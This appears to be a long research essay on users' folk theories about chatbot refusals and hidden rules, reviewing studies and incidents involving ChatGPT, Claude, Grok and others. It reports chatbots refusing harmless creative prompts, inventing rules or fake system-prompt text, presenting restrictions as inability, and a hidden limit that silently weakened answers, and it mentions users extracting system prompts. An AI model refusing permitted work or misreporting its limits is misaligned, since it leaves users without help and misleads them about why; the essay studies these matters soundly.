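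Many chatbot users probably believe that certain words are banned, though the evidence is indirect. TikTok creators who write "unalive" for "kill" already assume that software looks for particular words, and they have little reason to drop that assumption when they use ChatGPT. Skill Struck's moderation software flags subjects such as horror, which a teacher could easily mistake for forbidden words.

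Several sources provide evidence for the agenda theory, though little of it concerns refusals. One of the British artists complained about the "sterilization of the technology" to meet commercial needs. On r/ChatGPT, posts about perceived bias in ChatGPT's responses were 1.6% of the total in January 2023 and 0.5% in November 2025, so political suspicion was a much smaller theme there than content policy. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of manipulative chatbot replies, included a politically slanted answer about an election, which 27 of the 34 participants recognised as manipulative. The researchers had chosen that answer for its slant, so the result shows that people can spot an agenda in a reply but doesn't show how often they imagine one behind a refusal.

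Users may plausibly take a refusal as a judgment of them, but there is little evidence that they do. The closest evidence comes from people who felt that a chatbot was watching or judging them in other ways. In Shi and colleagues' study, one participant objected to a chatbot "knowing too much detail" after it drew personal conclusions from earlier conversations. The belief would have some basis, since OpenAI applies tighter limits to accounts that it flags as teenage or high-risk.

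The theory of the gagged speaker starts from people's readiness to attribute a mind to these systems. In *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about the output of Stable Diffusion and found that they ascribed various "mental states" to it. A chatbot that writes "I can't" in the first person gives people more reason to do so than a program that only returns pictures. The share of r/ChatGPT posts about AI consciousness rose from 1.5% in January 2023 to 2.8% in April 2025. Dai and colleagues wrote a typical example, in which ChatGPT first denies being sentient and then, as the user keeps asking, seems to discover that it is. A believer would take the denial for the company's rule and the later admission for the truth, but a model that tends to follow the user's lead would produce the same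 sequence.

Users don't seem to take a chatbot's refusals as a sign that it is careful about the answers it does give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each judged 18 exchanges with a system that refused never, seldom or often. They rated the answers from systems that refused as no more accurate than those from the system that always answered. These refusals were about missing knowledge, where caution is the natural explanation. A refusal over a murder scene gives people even less reason to infer that the chatbot is careful about facts.

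### The company, the model or the user

Shi and colleagues also asked whom people hold responsible for a chatbot's behaviour. Each of the 34 participants read 11 short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When it supported its answer with references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When it flattered the user, six held the user responsible, one of them because users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

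People seem to have blamed the company for what looked like a product decision and the model for what looked like a malfunction. If the same holds for refusals, users will blame the company for a polished stock refusal and the model for an odd or inconsistent one. They would often be wrong, because the stock refusal may come from an operator's filter, and the odd one from a classifier that the company deliberately tuned to block too much.

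The participants also differed over whether the chatbot had intentions. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, while others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life but then described its replies in terms of care or disappointment. So people can know the textbook account of a language model and still reason about it as they would about a person.

The sample was small and mostly young, and participants made every judgment in response to the researchers' questions. Responsibility also differs from cause, since someone can believe that a classifier blocked her message by accident and still hold the company responsible.

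### When the filter moves

Users of companion apps talk to the same artificial character for weeks or months, so they can compare a refusal with the character's earlier behavior. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) studied 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 about people's own romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. Software grouped the posts by topic, and reviewers named each group after reading a sample from it. Filters, moderation and company policy accounted for 25.7% of the posts, second only to technical problems at 31%. Over the years, discussion shifted from the relationships themselves towards these two subjects and the consequences for users' lives.

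Many of the posters were confused about what the apps allowed. One asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?", because it was now deleting even a kiss on the neck, though it had allowed far more explicit scenes the month before. When replies became shorter or shallower, people often blamed a new version of the model or stricter censorship. Some asked whether a paid subscription would bring the old behaviour back, which amounts to a theory that the company restricts intimacy to sell it. Those who paid and saw no change were often disappointed.

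Other users mistook the effect of a filter for a change in the companion. One complained that their Replika was no longer as interested in sex, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a content restriction that the user experienced as a new personality. A small number implied that human moderators were shaping the replies as they were being written, which adds a motive to the belief held by the 6% in Mishra's poll. Replika users in particular complained that they couldn't reach anyone at the company, so they could only ask each other.

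The posts are good evidence of the range of explanations but weaker evidence of how common each one is. Five forums, all devoted to Replika or Character.AI, supplied 93.6% of the posts. About nine in ten posters posted only once, so the study can't track how a person's theory changes. It also kept only posts in which the writer disclosed a relationship with a chatbot, which leaves out people who ran into the same filters on the same apps but had no such relationship.

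### Learning by trial and error

In both Li's focus groups and Di Lodovico's interviews, people built theories by using the system and thinking about its responses. Di Lodovico and colleagues call this process inductive when a person works from particular results to a general idea, and deductive when she starts with an idea and uses it to explain the results. The novelist who already thinks AI companies are prudish is reasoning deductively when she interprets the chatbot's refusal.

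Even researchers find refusals hard to learn from. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI tools help design interactive stories. GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts and labelled them "violative cyber content" over several attempts. Some of the refusals in the benchmark went away when the researchers tried again, and others only when they added that the content was fictitious.

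Suppose three users each run into one of these cases and draw a sensible conclusion from what they see. The first resends her prompt, gets an answer and decides that refusals are random. The second adds a note about fiction before retrying, gets an answer and decides that the note worked, although the original prompt might have succeeded on a second try. The third gets the cyber label every time and concludes that her fairy tale contains something forbidden.

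The second user could check her discovery with six more messages, sending each version of her request three more times in fresh conversations. Suppose the model refuses the request half the time whatever the wording (an invented figure). The chance of three refusals for the old wording and three answers for the new one is then 0.5⁶, or one in 64. The check would therefore expose nearly all such false discoveries, but a user who already has her murder scene has no reason to run it.

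Experience also affects what people think the rules ought to be. According to *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments, while the user's intent accounted for almost none.

### Analogies, vocabulary and other people

Li and colleagues found that people also draw analogies with familiar objects and try to interpret technical terms such as "machine learning". A user who compares a chatbot to a search engine sees a refusal as hiding a result, while one who compares it to a person assumes the refusal has a reason and starts to look for a motive.

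Everyday language encourages people to compare chatbots to humans. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people lacked clear words for how chatbots process information and used human ones such as "thinking" instead. The chat format also encourages the comparison. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* explains that a few natural-sounding replies are enough to trigger the habits people have when they talk to each other.

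The industry's vocabulary probably encourages the filter theory. "Guardrail" and "filter" both describe something separate from the thing they restrain, and Amazon's cloud platform can show customers the phrase "content filters". This description is accurate for a classifier but misleading for a refusal that the model learned in training, and no everyday word conveys the difference.

Publicity about AI can also change people's beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found the effect its title describes, so an advert or a news story can influence how much of a mind people see in a model before they use it. The studies were about mental capacities, not rules, but someone who has heard a chatbot described as a companion will probably be quicker to think that its company is silencing it.

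Users pick up more specific theories from friends and forums. Someone who asks on a forum whether their companion chatbot's filter has changed will hear from other people whose chats also went wrong that month, because those who had no trouble are less likely to be reading the thread. These replies are useful if the filter did change, but plenty of people in the thread will think it changed even if it didn't. Each of them may have seen only ordinary variation between replies.

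Users have different ideas of what a chatbot is. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) identified four mental models among 21 people interviewed about products such as Google Gemini and ChatGPT. Two people in the same thread may both blame "the filter" when one means part of the model and the other means another company's software.

### Reading the system prompt

System prompts seem to reveal the hidden rules, because they contain actual instructions in plain language. Some developers publish theirs, and users circulate others that they believe have leaked. It is hard to tell how many people's beliefs come directly from these texts. A screenshot of a single leaked line can reach a large audience, and most viewers will never read the rest of the prompt.

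Even a genuine system prompt shows only part of what shapes a reply. It won't contain the refusals the model learned in training or a classifier's settings, and an operator's app may use a different prompt from the developer's own. A reader who finds no rule about violence in the prompt might conclude that the model has none, when it learned one in training. Prompts also go out of date. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's prompt in January 2026, so anyone using an earlier copy to explain the model's new behaviour would have had the wrong version.

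Users often obtain leaked prompts by getting a chatbot to print its instructions, but the chatbot may copy them exactly, paraphrase them, or invent text that resembles a system prompt. Getting the same text several times in fresh conversations is some evidence that it is real. A prompt published by the company is better evidence, because the company can be held accountable for it.

### Asking the model

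The easiest way to find out about a rule is to ask the chatbot. The model generates its explanation by predicting text, as it does with everything else it writes, and it usually has no record of what caused the refusal. How reliable the explanation is depends on which layer caused the refusal.

If the rule was in the system prompt, the model can read it and report it, though the operator may have told it to keep the prompt confidential. If the refusal came from training, the model has no written rule to consult. It can produce a plausible rule for an AI company to have, drawing on what it learned about such rules in training, but this might not match what made it refuse. If a classifier blocked the message, the model had no part in the decision. In Claude's apps, a model from the Opus line usually takes over after a block, so a user who asks for the reason may be asking a different model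 from the one they first wrote to.

The reasons given in refusals are not very stable from one model to the next. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sorted these reasons, which it calls "sometimes dubious", into four kinds: excessive length, content policy violations, risk of spreading misinformation, and legal risk. Length was the stated reason in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's, while content policy was cited much more often in GPT-5's. Someone who relied on these explanations would have concluded that the main obstacle was length with GPT-4.1 and subject matter with GPT-5. The two models may really have had different limits, but the explanations alone can't establish that.

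Some chatbot refusals present a restriction as an inability. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models describe political figures, quotes a refusal that begins "I do not have access to actual data on people". This is doubtful as a general claim, because language models learn a great deal about well-known politicians from their training text. A user who believes it will assume the model lacks the information and look elsewhere, when a differently worded question might have got an answer.

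A researcher who counts the reasons that models give can't tell how often those reasons are false unless she knows the true rule. With a system prompt this is fairly simple, because she can write the rule herself, ask the model about its instructions and compare its answer with what she wrote. With a trained limit, she would have to compare the rule that the model states with what it refuses over many attempts. An ordinary user can do this on a small scale, for example by asking for a scene with a sprained ankle after the chatbot says that it never describes injuries.

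Few people are likely to check the reason a chatbot gives for refusing, because an explanation is satisfying in itself. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, some refusals came with an explanation that the system had too little relevant information or that its information conflicted. The researchers had assigned these reasons in advance, and the questions came from a test with known answers. Participants were nevertheless more satisfied with explained refusals than with unexplained ones, as long as refusals were infrequent. Those who were satisfied with a reason did not necessarily believe it.

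People can use knowledge from outside the conversation to question a chatbot's confident claims. In the scenario with the false counsellor, 29 of Shi and colleagues' 34 participants recognised the manipulation, knowing that a chatbot can't hold a counselling licence. One participant was suspicious of the chatbot's references because she had followed such links before and found that the content didn't match.

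When a chatbot invents a rule, the user usually has no fact to check it against. She knows that the company has rules she hasn't seen, and a specific, official-sounding one fits what she expects. The chatbot also seems like an authority on its own limits, much as a bank clerk is on the bank's policy. One participant with very little knowledge of AI told Shi and colleagues that they would "immediately assume that the AI is right" about a flattering estimate of the participant's intelligence, though the participant had far more evidence on the subject than the chatbot did.

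Asking again in the same conversation doesn't help much. The model predicts its next answer from text that now includes its first explanation, so it will tend to repeat the rule and perhaps add details, which looks like confirmation to the user. If she posts a screenshot without the questions that led up to the answer, other people will see what appears to be a chatbot admitting to a secret rule.

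## Suspected hidden rules that proved real, half right or wrong

Some of the secret rules that users suspected turned out to exist. In other cases, users noticed a real change but were wrong about its cause. A user who says that a company made its chatbot worse to save money is claiming both that the replies got worse and that saving money was the reason. If she has kept the chatbot's old replies, she can use them to show a drop in quality, but not its cause.

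### Sensitive messages in ChatGPT

In September 2025, many paying ChatGPT users came to believe that a different model from the one they had selected was answering them. Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum differed on what the screen showed. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported replies labelled "GPT-5 used" in conversations set to GPT-4o, an older model. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, the poster believed that GPT-5 was answering while the screen still showed GPT-4o.

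Better evidence came from technical data attached to the replies, which identified the model that produced each one. On 27 September a user reported on X that some replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had never documented. The next day a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 exchanges to work out what triggered the switch to this model, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Other users got similar results, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and there appeared to be another model for requests that might be illegal.

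Lex concluded that the router reacted to almost any emotional or personal language, including friendly remarks and questions about the chatbot's persona. The most useful comparison was between two requests for a summary of the previous reply, one plain and the other with added praise and the name the user had given the chatbot. Only the friendlier request went to the safety model. This suggests that tone mattered, but the requests differed in two ways and Lex reports only one try of each. Lex also concentrated on messages that had triggered the switch, so the results can't show how many similar messages did not trigger it.

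OpenAI confirmed the routing on 28 September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company had started testing "a new safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could move a single message to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Turley's description was closer to Lex's than to OpenAI's announcement of 2 September, which had described similar routing only for moments of "acute distress".

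Users were therefore right that their messages were being rerouted and roughly right about what triggered it, but their theories about the motive were weaker. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum user insisted that OpenAI rerouted messages "for no other reason than to save resources", and claimed to have screenshots proving that the content was harmless. But software that detects sensitive topics will also reroute harmless messages if it is tuned too broadly, which is what Lex's examples suggest. Switching to a reasoning model is also an odd way to save money, since reasoning models generate more text for each answer and usually cost more to run.

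The same screenshots would better support a different complaint, that the system interfered with ordinary conversations. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers couldn't turn the system off and often couldn't tell when it was active. One subscriber called the menu of models "basically UI theater".

### The GPT-5 router

Seven weeks earlier, users had been arguing about a different router, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 ran as a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slower and stronger. The router chose between them mainly by how much reasoning a request seemed to need, whereas the safety routing in September depended on how sensitive the topic was.

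As Goldman (2025) points out in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, OpenAI disclosed this router in its launch post and listed the variants in the system card, a technical document published with the model. Many users nevertheless assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. They couldn't see, however, which variant had answered a particular message.

Users noticed that GPT-5 often seemed worse than the models it had replaced. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says some felt that the router now sent all their requests to cheaper, weaker models. Willison (2025) quotes an 8 August update in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Users who blamed the router for that day's poor answers were right.

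Repairing the router did not remove the cause of the complaints, because a working router also gives some people a weaker model. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quoted the next day, wrote that people who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within a single conversation. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the router had failed or had worked as OpenAI intended. Some of the disappointment may have had no technical cause. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) noted that the company's leaders had spent a long time raising expectations.

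Altman said before the launch that the router would replace a confusing menu. The experts Goldman interviewed also saw economic reasons for routing, and OpenAI could easily have wanted both a simpler menu and lower costs. Users were wrong that every request went to a weak model. OpenAI promised to make it clearer which model was answering, which would let them check this themselves.

### Did Anthropic make Claude worse on purpose?

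In August and early September 2025, Claude's users reported worse and less consistent answers, and some accused Anthropic of degrading the model deliberately. Willison (2025) said in *Anthropic status* that the company had addressed this accusation directly. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors".

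Anthropic blamed three bugs, described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). From 5 August, one of them sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a much longer context window. The share rose after engineers on 29 August changed how they spread traffic between servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

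About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one programmer could keep getting poor responses while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. Customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud were almost unaffected. Someone who sent the same requests by both routes could have found evidence that the fault was in how Anthropic ran the model, not in the model itself.

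Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes discarded the most probable token, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, which looks much like ordinary variation between replies.

Users noticed the trouble, but Anthropic's own evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

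Almost all the evidence against a deliberate policy comes from Anthropic, which would have good reason to deny having one. Still, the symptoms fit its account. Some English replies contained Thai characters, for example, which an attempt to save money would be unlikely to cause. The bugs don't rule out another cause, but they explain much of the problem without one.

Complaints started again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes users reporting very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again named three overlapping changes and repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models.

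Yet with one of those changes, Anthropic knowingly accepted weaker answers. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before replying, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The lower setting also let users do more within their usage limits. Anthropic explained the change in a notice in the tool, then reversed it on 7 April after users said they would rather have the better answers.

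A user who said that Anthropic had made Claude Code less intelligent on purpose would have been half right. The company knowingly gave up some quality, but it did so to make replies faster, and it told people what it was doing. Its denial is true only if "degrade" doesn't cover such a trade.

The other two changes did harm that Anthropic had not expected. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made people use up their allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse text it had stored. Few users who saw both problems would have guessed they had the same cause, and an allowance that suddenly ran out sooner would have looked like the company was cutting costs.

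The last change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. The instruction was a real hidden rule about length, and it affected code quality by accident.

### A deliberate limit that users read about

In June 2026, Anthropic did weaken answers on purpose by placing a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5's help in building frontier language models. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, critics learned of the limit from a paragraph in the 319-page system card, and the backlash began within hours of the release. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch post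 listed the model's other safeguards but left this one out.

Users had almost no time to detect the limit themselves, and they might never have managed it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card at length. The card listed methods of applying the limit, such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, none of which would produce a refusal. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, worried that the limit might also affect ordinary work like his.

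The silence may have had a security purpose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that a visible block shows attackers which attempts have failed, which helps them improve the next one. But it also points out that users can't report a false alarm they can't see. After apologising, Anthropic began sending these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling users when it did so. One commenter on the article said they were switched while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and that the work was good enough that they wouldn't have known without the notice.

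This narrow limit does not show that Anthropic's earlier denials were false, because those were about Claude's general quality. But it gives users a reason to think deliberate weakening is more common than they had supposed, and so to suspect it even when the cause is another bug, as with shadowbans.

### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Some suspicions about it were unusually easy to check because xAI let users read its system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction there to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had removed it once people pointed it out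 (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

On 14 May, Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The leading theory was that someone had edited the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI confirmed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok how to respond on a political topic. The company didn't say who made it. Many people noted that Musk often makes similar claims about South Africa, which is a reason to ask whether he was involved but doesn't show that he was.

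The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci had received a reply from Grok explaining that its prompt had changed, along with the purported new text. The explanation matched xAI's later account, but Platformer was still right to warn readers not to rely on it, since chatbots can invent such text.

In July 2025, users complained that Grok had shifted to the right. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to instructions xAI had just added to Grok's prompt, including one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported his explanation but said it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. The timing and wording of the instructions support Hansen's explanation. Stronger evidence would come from asking the same model the same political questions many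 times under the old and new prompts.

### A blocked name and a lazy December

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began a reply and stopped with an error when it reached the name. The theory of banned words was correct in this case, and anyone could confirm it in a minute. Users had much less evidence for their theories about who wanted the name banned. Some suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, while others thought someone had made a request under European privacy law.

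OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name that made the block famous, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it. A few other names stayed blocked, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Both men had complained publicly that ChatGPT made false accusations against them. A legal motive is therefore plausible for those two names, but it does not explain the block on the first one.

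In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 was getting lazy and leaving work unfinished. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some people proposed that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that people slow down in December. This was possible in principle, because ChatGPT's system prompt included the date.

The developer Rob Lynch tested the winter explanation for the model's laziness by telling it that the month was either May or December. The December replies were about 5% shorter, a statistically significant difference. Ian Arawjo, a researcher who studies how people use AI, then found no significant difference in a smaller test, though a test that size could have missed a small effect. But a reply that is 5% shorter would not explain why the model left whole pieces of code for the user to write. The laziness was real enough for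 OpenAI to release a version in January 2024 that was meant to reduce it, but the winter explanation never got good support.

### Noticing a change and explaining it

Users had noticed something real in each of these disputes, except for the limit on Fable 5, which they read about, but they were much less reliable at identifying causes. They did best with ChatGPT's safety routing and Grok's prompt, where they could read the name of a model or the text of an instruction. With Claude in 2025, most could judge only by the quality of the replies, and those who suspected a deliberate policy missed the bugs. Even the users who correctly identified the mechanism had little evidence about the motive.

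Regular users are well placed to notice a change because they have months of earlier replies to compare, and thousands of them may run into the same problem in the same week. But more complaints do little to identify the cause, since a bug, a weaker model or a new instruction can make replies worse. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as a model label, the text of a prompt or the company's record of what it changed and when.

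These cases can't show how often users' suspicions are right. They became well known because many people complained and, in most of them, a company responded. Suspicions that come to nothing rarely get a public investigation. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and the companies behind them. Of the posts they analysed for sentiment, they classified 38% as negative. With complaints this common, some people will be complaining whenever a company makes a real mistake and will look perceptive afterwards.

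The volume of complaints isn't a reliable warning of real problems. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%, despite the bugs of August and September 2025. On Reddit's shadowban forum, where researchers could check every suspicion, nearly all were false. A similar count for chatbots would require a company to compare every complaint with its record of changes, and McAllister reports that in 2025 Anthropic had no clear way to connect the two.

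## How beliefs about hidden rules affect trust

A suspected rule can lower one kind of trust in a chatbot without affecting the others. People use the word "trust" for judgments about whether its answers are accurate, whether the model is fair, and whether the company is honest about its rules. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a murder scene, for example, may think its rules are unfair to crime writers but still believe what it tells her about gunshot wounds and think the company has been open about the rules.

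A rule can reduce users' trust in a chatbot's answers or in the company behind it, depending on what they think the rule does. A rule that openly blocks violent scenes gives them no reason to doubt the chatbot's facts, because it removes some answers without changing the rest. But users who read Grok's instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation had good reason to doubt what Grok wrote about either man, though not what it wrote about unrelated topics such as cooking. In the 2025 dispute over ChatGPT's routing, many subscribers objected that OpenAI had not told them which model was answering, although some of them may have been getting more accurate answers than before.

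Users can also trust a model too much when it applies a rule without any visible sign. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. A comparison of expected and actual replies showed that many of the others left out or reworded important material. Someone who counted only errors and empty replies would have estimated the censorship at under 2%.

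An experiment on political bias suggests that doubts about fairness spread only weakly to other kinds of trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the stronger of two treatments lowered participants' ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information by only 0.10. The two questions were not quite comparable, because one was about the conversation participants had just had and the other was about AI in general, and a single conversation is less likely to change general opinions.

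Refusals may do little harm to trust in accuracy. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate a whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the scores did not differ noticeably between systems that refused none, two or four of 18 questions. Participants were still more satisfied with invented answers than with individual refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than true ones. But these refusals were about missing knowledge, so they gave participants no reason to resent a hidden rule.

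### What makes a refusal better or worse

*Let Them Down Easy!*, by Zheng and colleagues, tested refusals that looked more like rule enforcement. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight exchanges. Every exchange began with an innocent-looking question and a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee table book or from someone who wanted to offend people.

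Participants then saw one of five kinds of reply that the researchers had prepared. The reply answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but offered something related, or gave general information without the useful details. For half the participants, the chatbot answered the harmless requests in full and limited its help with the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse. All participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, and the table shows the difference between each kind of reply and a full answer.

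| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Offer of something related | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Flat refusals did worst on every measure. Satisfaction fell less than half as much with partial help as with a flat refusal. Explaining the refusal improved transparency more than any other measure, but it left people nearly as frustrated as a flat refusal did. Helpfulness fell by 3.68 points with a flat refusal, 3.08 with an explained one and 1.42 with partial help.

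The user's imagined motive explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any rating, and almost none of the variation in satisfaction. These figures understate its effect because they average over replies that helped and replies that refused. If people dislike both refusals of harmless requests and help with malicious ones, the two reactions partly cancel out.

The paper's coefficients imply that people rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points less appropriate when the user's motive was harmless than when it was malicious. Adding a reason to the refusal of a harmless request raised the rating by roughly the same amount. Partial help was rated about 2.4 points higher than a flat refusal when the motive was harmless and 1.1 points higher when it was malicious. Overall, the style of the response affected ratings more than the user's motive did.

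Zheng and colleagues' regression can't support their further conclusion that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. It includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, but in this experiment the motive and the reply together determine whether they matched, so the regression can't separate the effects. Adding up its coefficients gives the opposite result for flat refusals, with satisfaction about 0.7 points lower among people with harmless motives.

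The participants were playing roles, and the questions sounded innocent whatever the motive. Refusing a question about the benefits of a balanced diet, for example, would look strange even to someone imagining that they planned a misleading advert. The results may therefore not apply to obviously dangerous requests. The researchers also did not measure trust directly. The closest measures were transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again.

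People rated the partial answers as the most transparent of the four limited replies, even though the researchers wrote them to be vague and to avoid mentioning that anything was missing. People may have given higher ratings to whatever helped them most. The offer of something related was more candid, because it admitted that the chatbot was declining, but it did worse on every measure in the table. It also gave people less of what they had asked for, so the experiment can't show whether candour itself lowered the ratings.

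A company that designed its refusals to maximise satisfaction ratings taken after a single reply would have reason to hide its limits. Hiding them would please users until they found out, as they did with Anthropic's silent limit on Claude Fable 5. The company would then lose users' trust in its honesty, which the ratings would not have measured.

### Refusals that sound like moral judgments

Refusals can also imply that the user has done something wrong. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tended to apologise and then moralise, telling users what was "important" and "not appropriate", even when someone wanted help with a plot.

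The apologies have since become rare. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on research into how people soften a refusal to protect the other person's self-image. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies with the help of another model. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, they did so in only 0 to 4%. Across all the models, 90% of refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge such as "I don't think I can". But 55% included an offer to help with something else, and 39% provided an alternative.

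The reasons given in these refusals could easily mislead users about who made the rule. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Only 6% mentioned the company's policies or the model's guidelines, 1% cited an inability, and the other 23% gave no reason. So a user who runs into a company's rule usually reads what sounds like the model's own moral opinion. This could encourage her to believe that the system has judged her, especially if she doesn't know that a rule exists.

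Moral criticism is harder to defend when the user may be in distress. Li and colleagues found that refusals about suicide and self-harm expressed more sympathy than other refusals, but around 40% still presented the request as wrong. They worry that this could deepen a user's shame. They did not test how people reacted, so their results do not show how this language affects trust.

The evidence that people dislike ethical refusals is stronger than the evidence that they dislike the moralising in them. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and choose the better answer. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary replies, technical refusals won only 13% of the time and ethical refusals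 4%.

But replies that raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary replies. People seem to have tolerated moral comments that came with help. Ethical refusals could also have scored lower because of the requests involved. When someone asks for today's gold price, a reply saying that the model has no current data may be better than one with an invented number, but a refusal to write a crude joke has no such advantage over a reply that contains one.

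Pasch also found that people were less hostile to refusals when the request was clearly sensitive or when the refusal addressed the details of the request. Both results fit the idea that people accept a limit more readily when they can see why it applies to them.

### Do refusals ignore the user's situation?

Users often complain that a chatbot reacted to a forbidden subject and ignored their reasons. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested a version of this complaint with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. In the other cases, the user had a good reason to disobey because the authority had no right to impose the rule, or because the rule was absurd, unfairly applied or in need of an exception. One case involved a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship.

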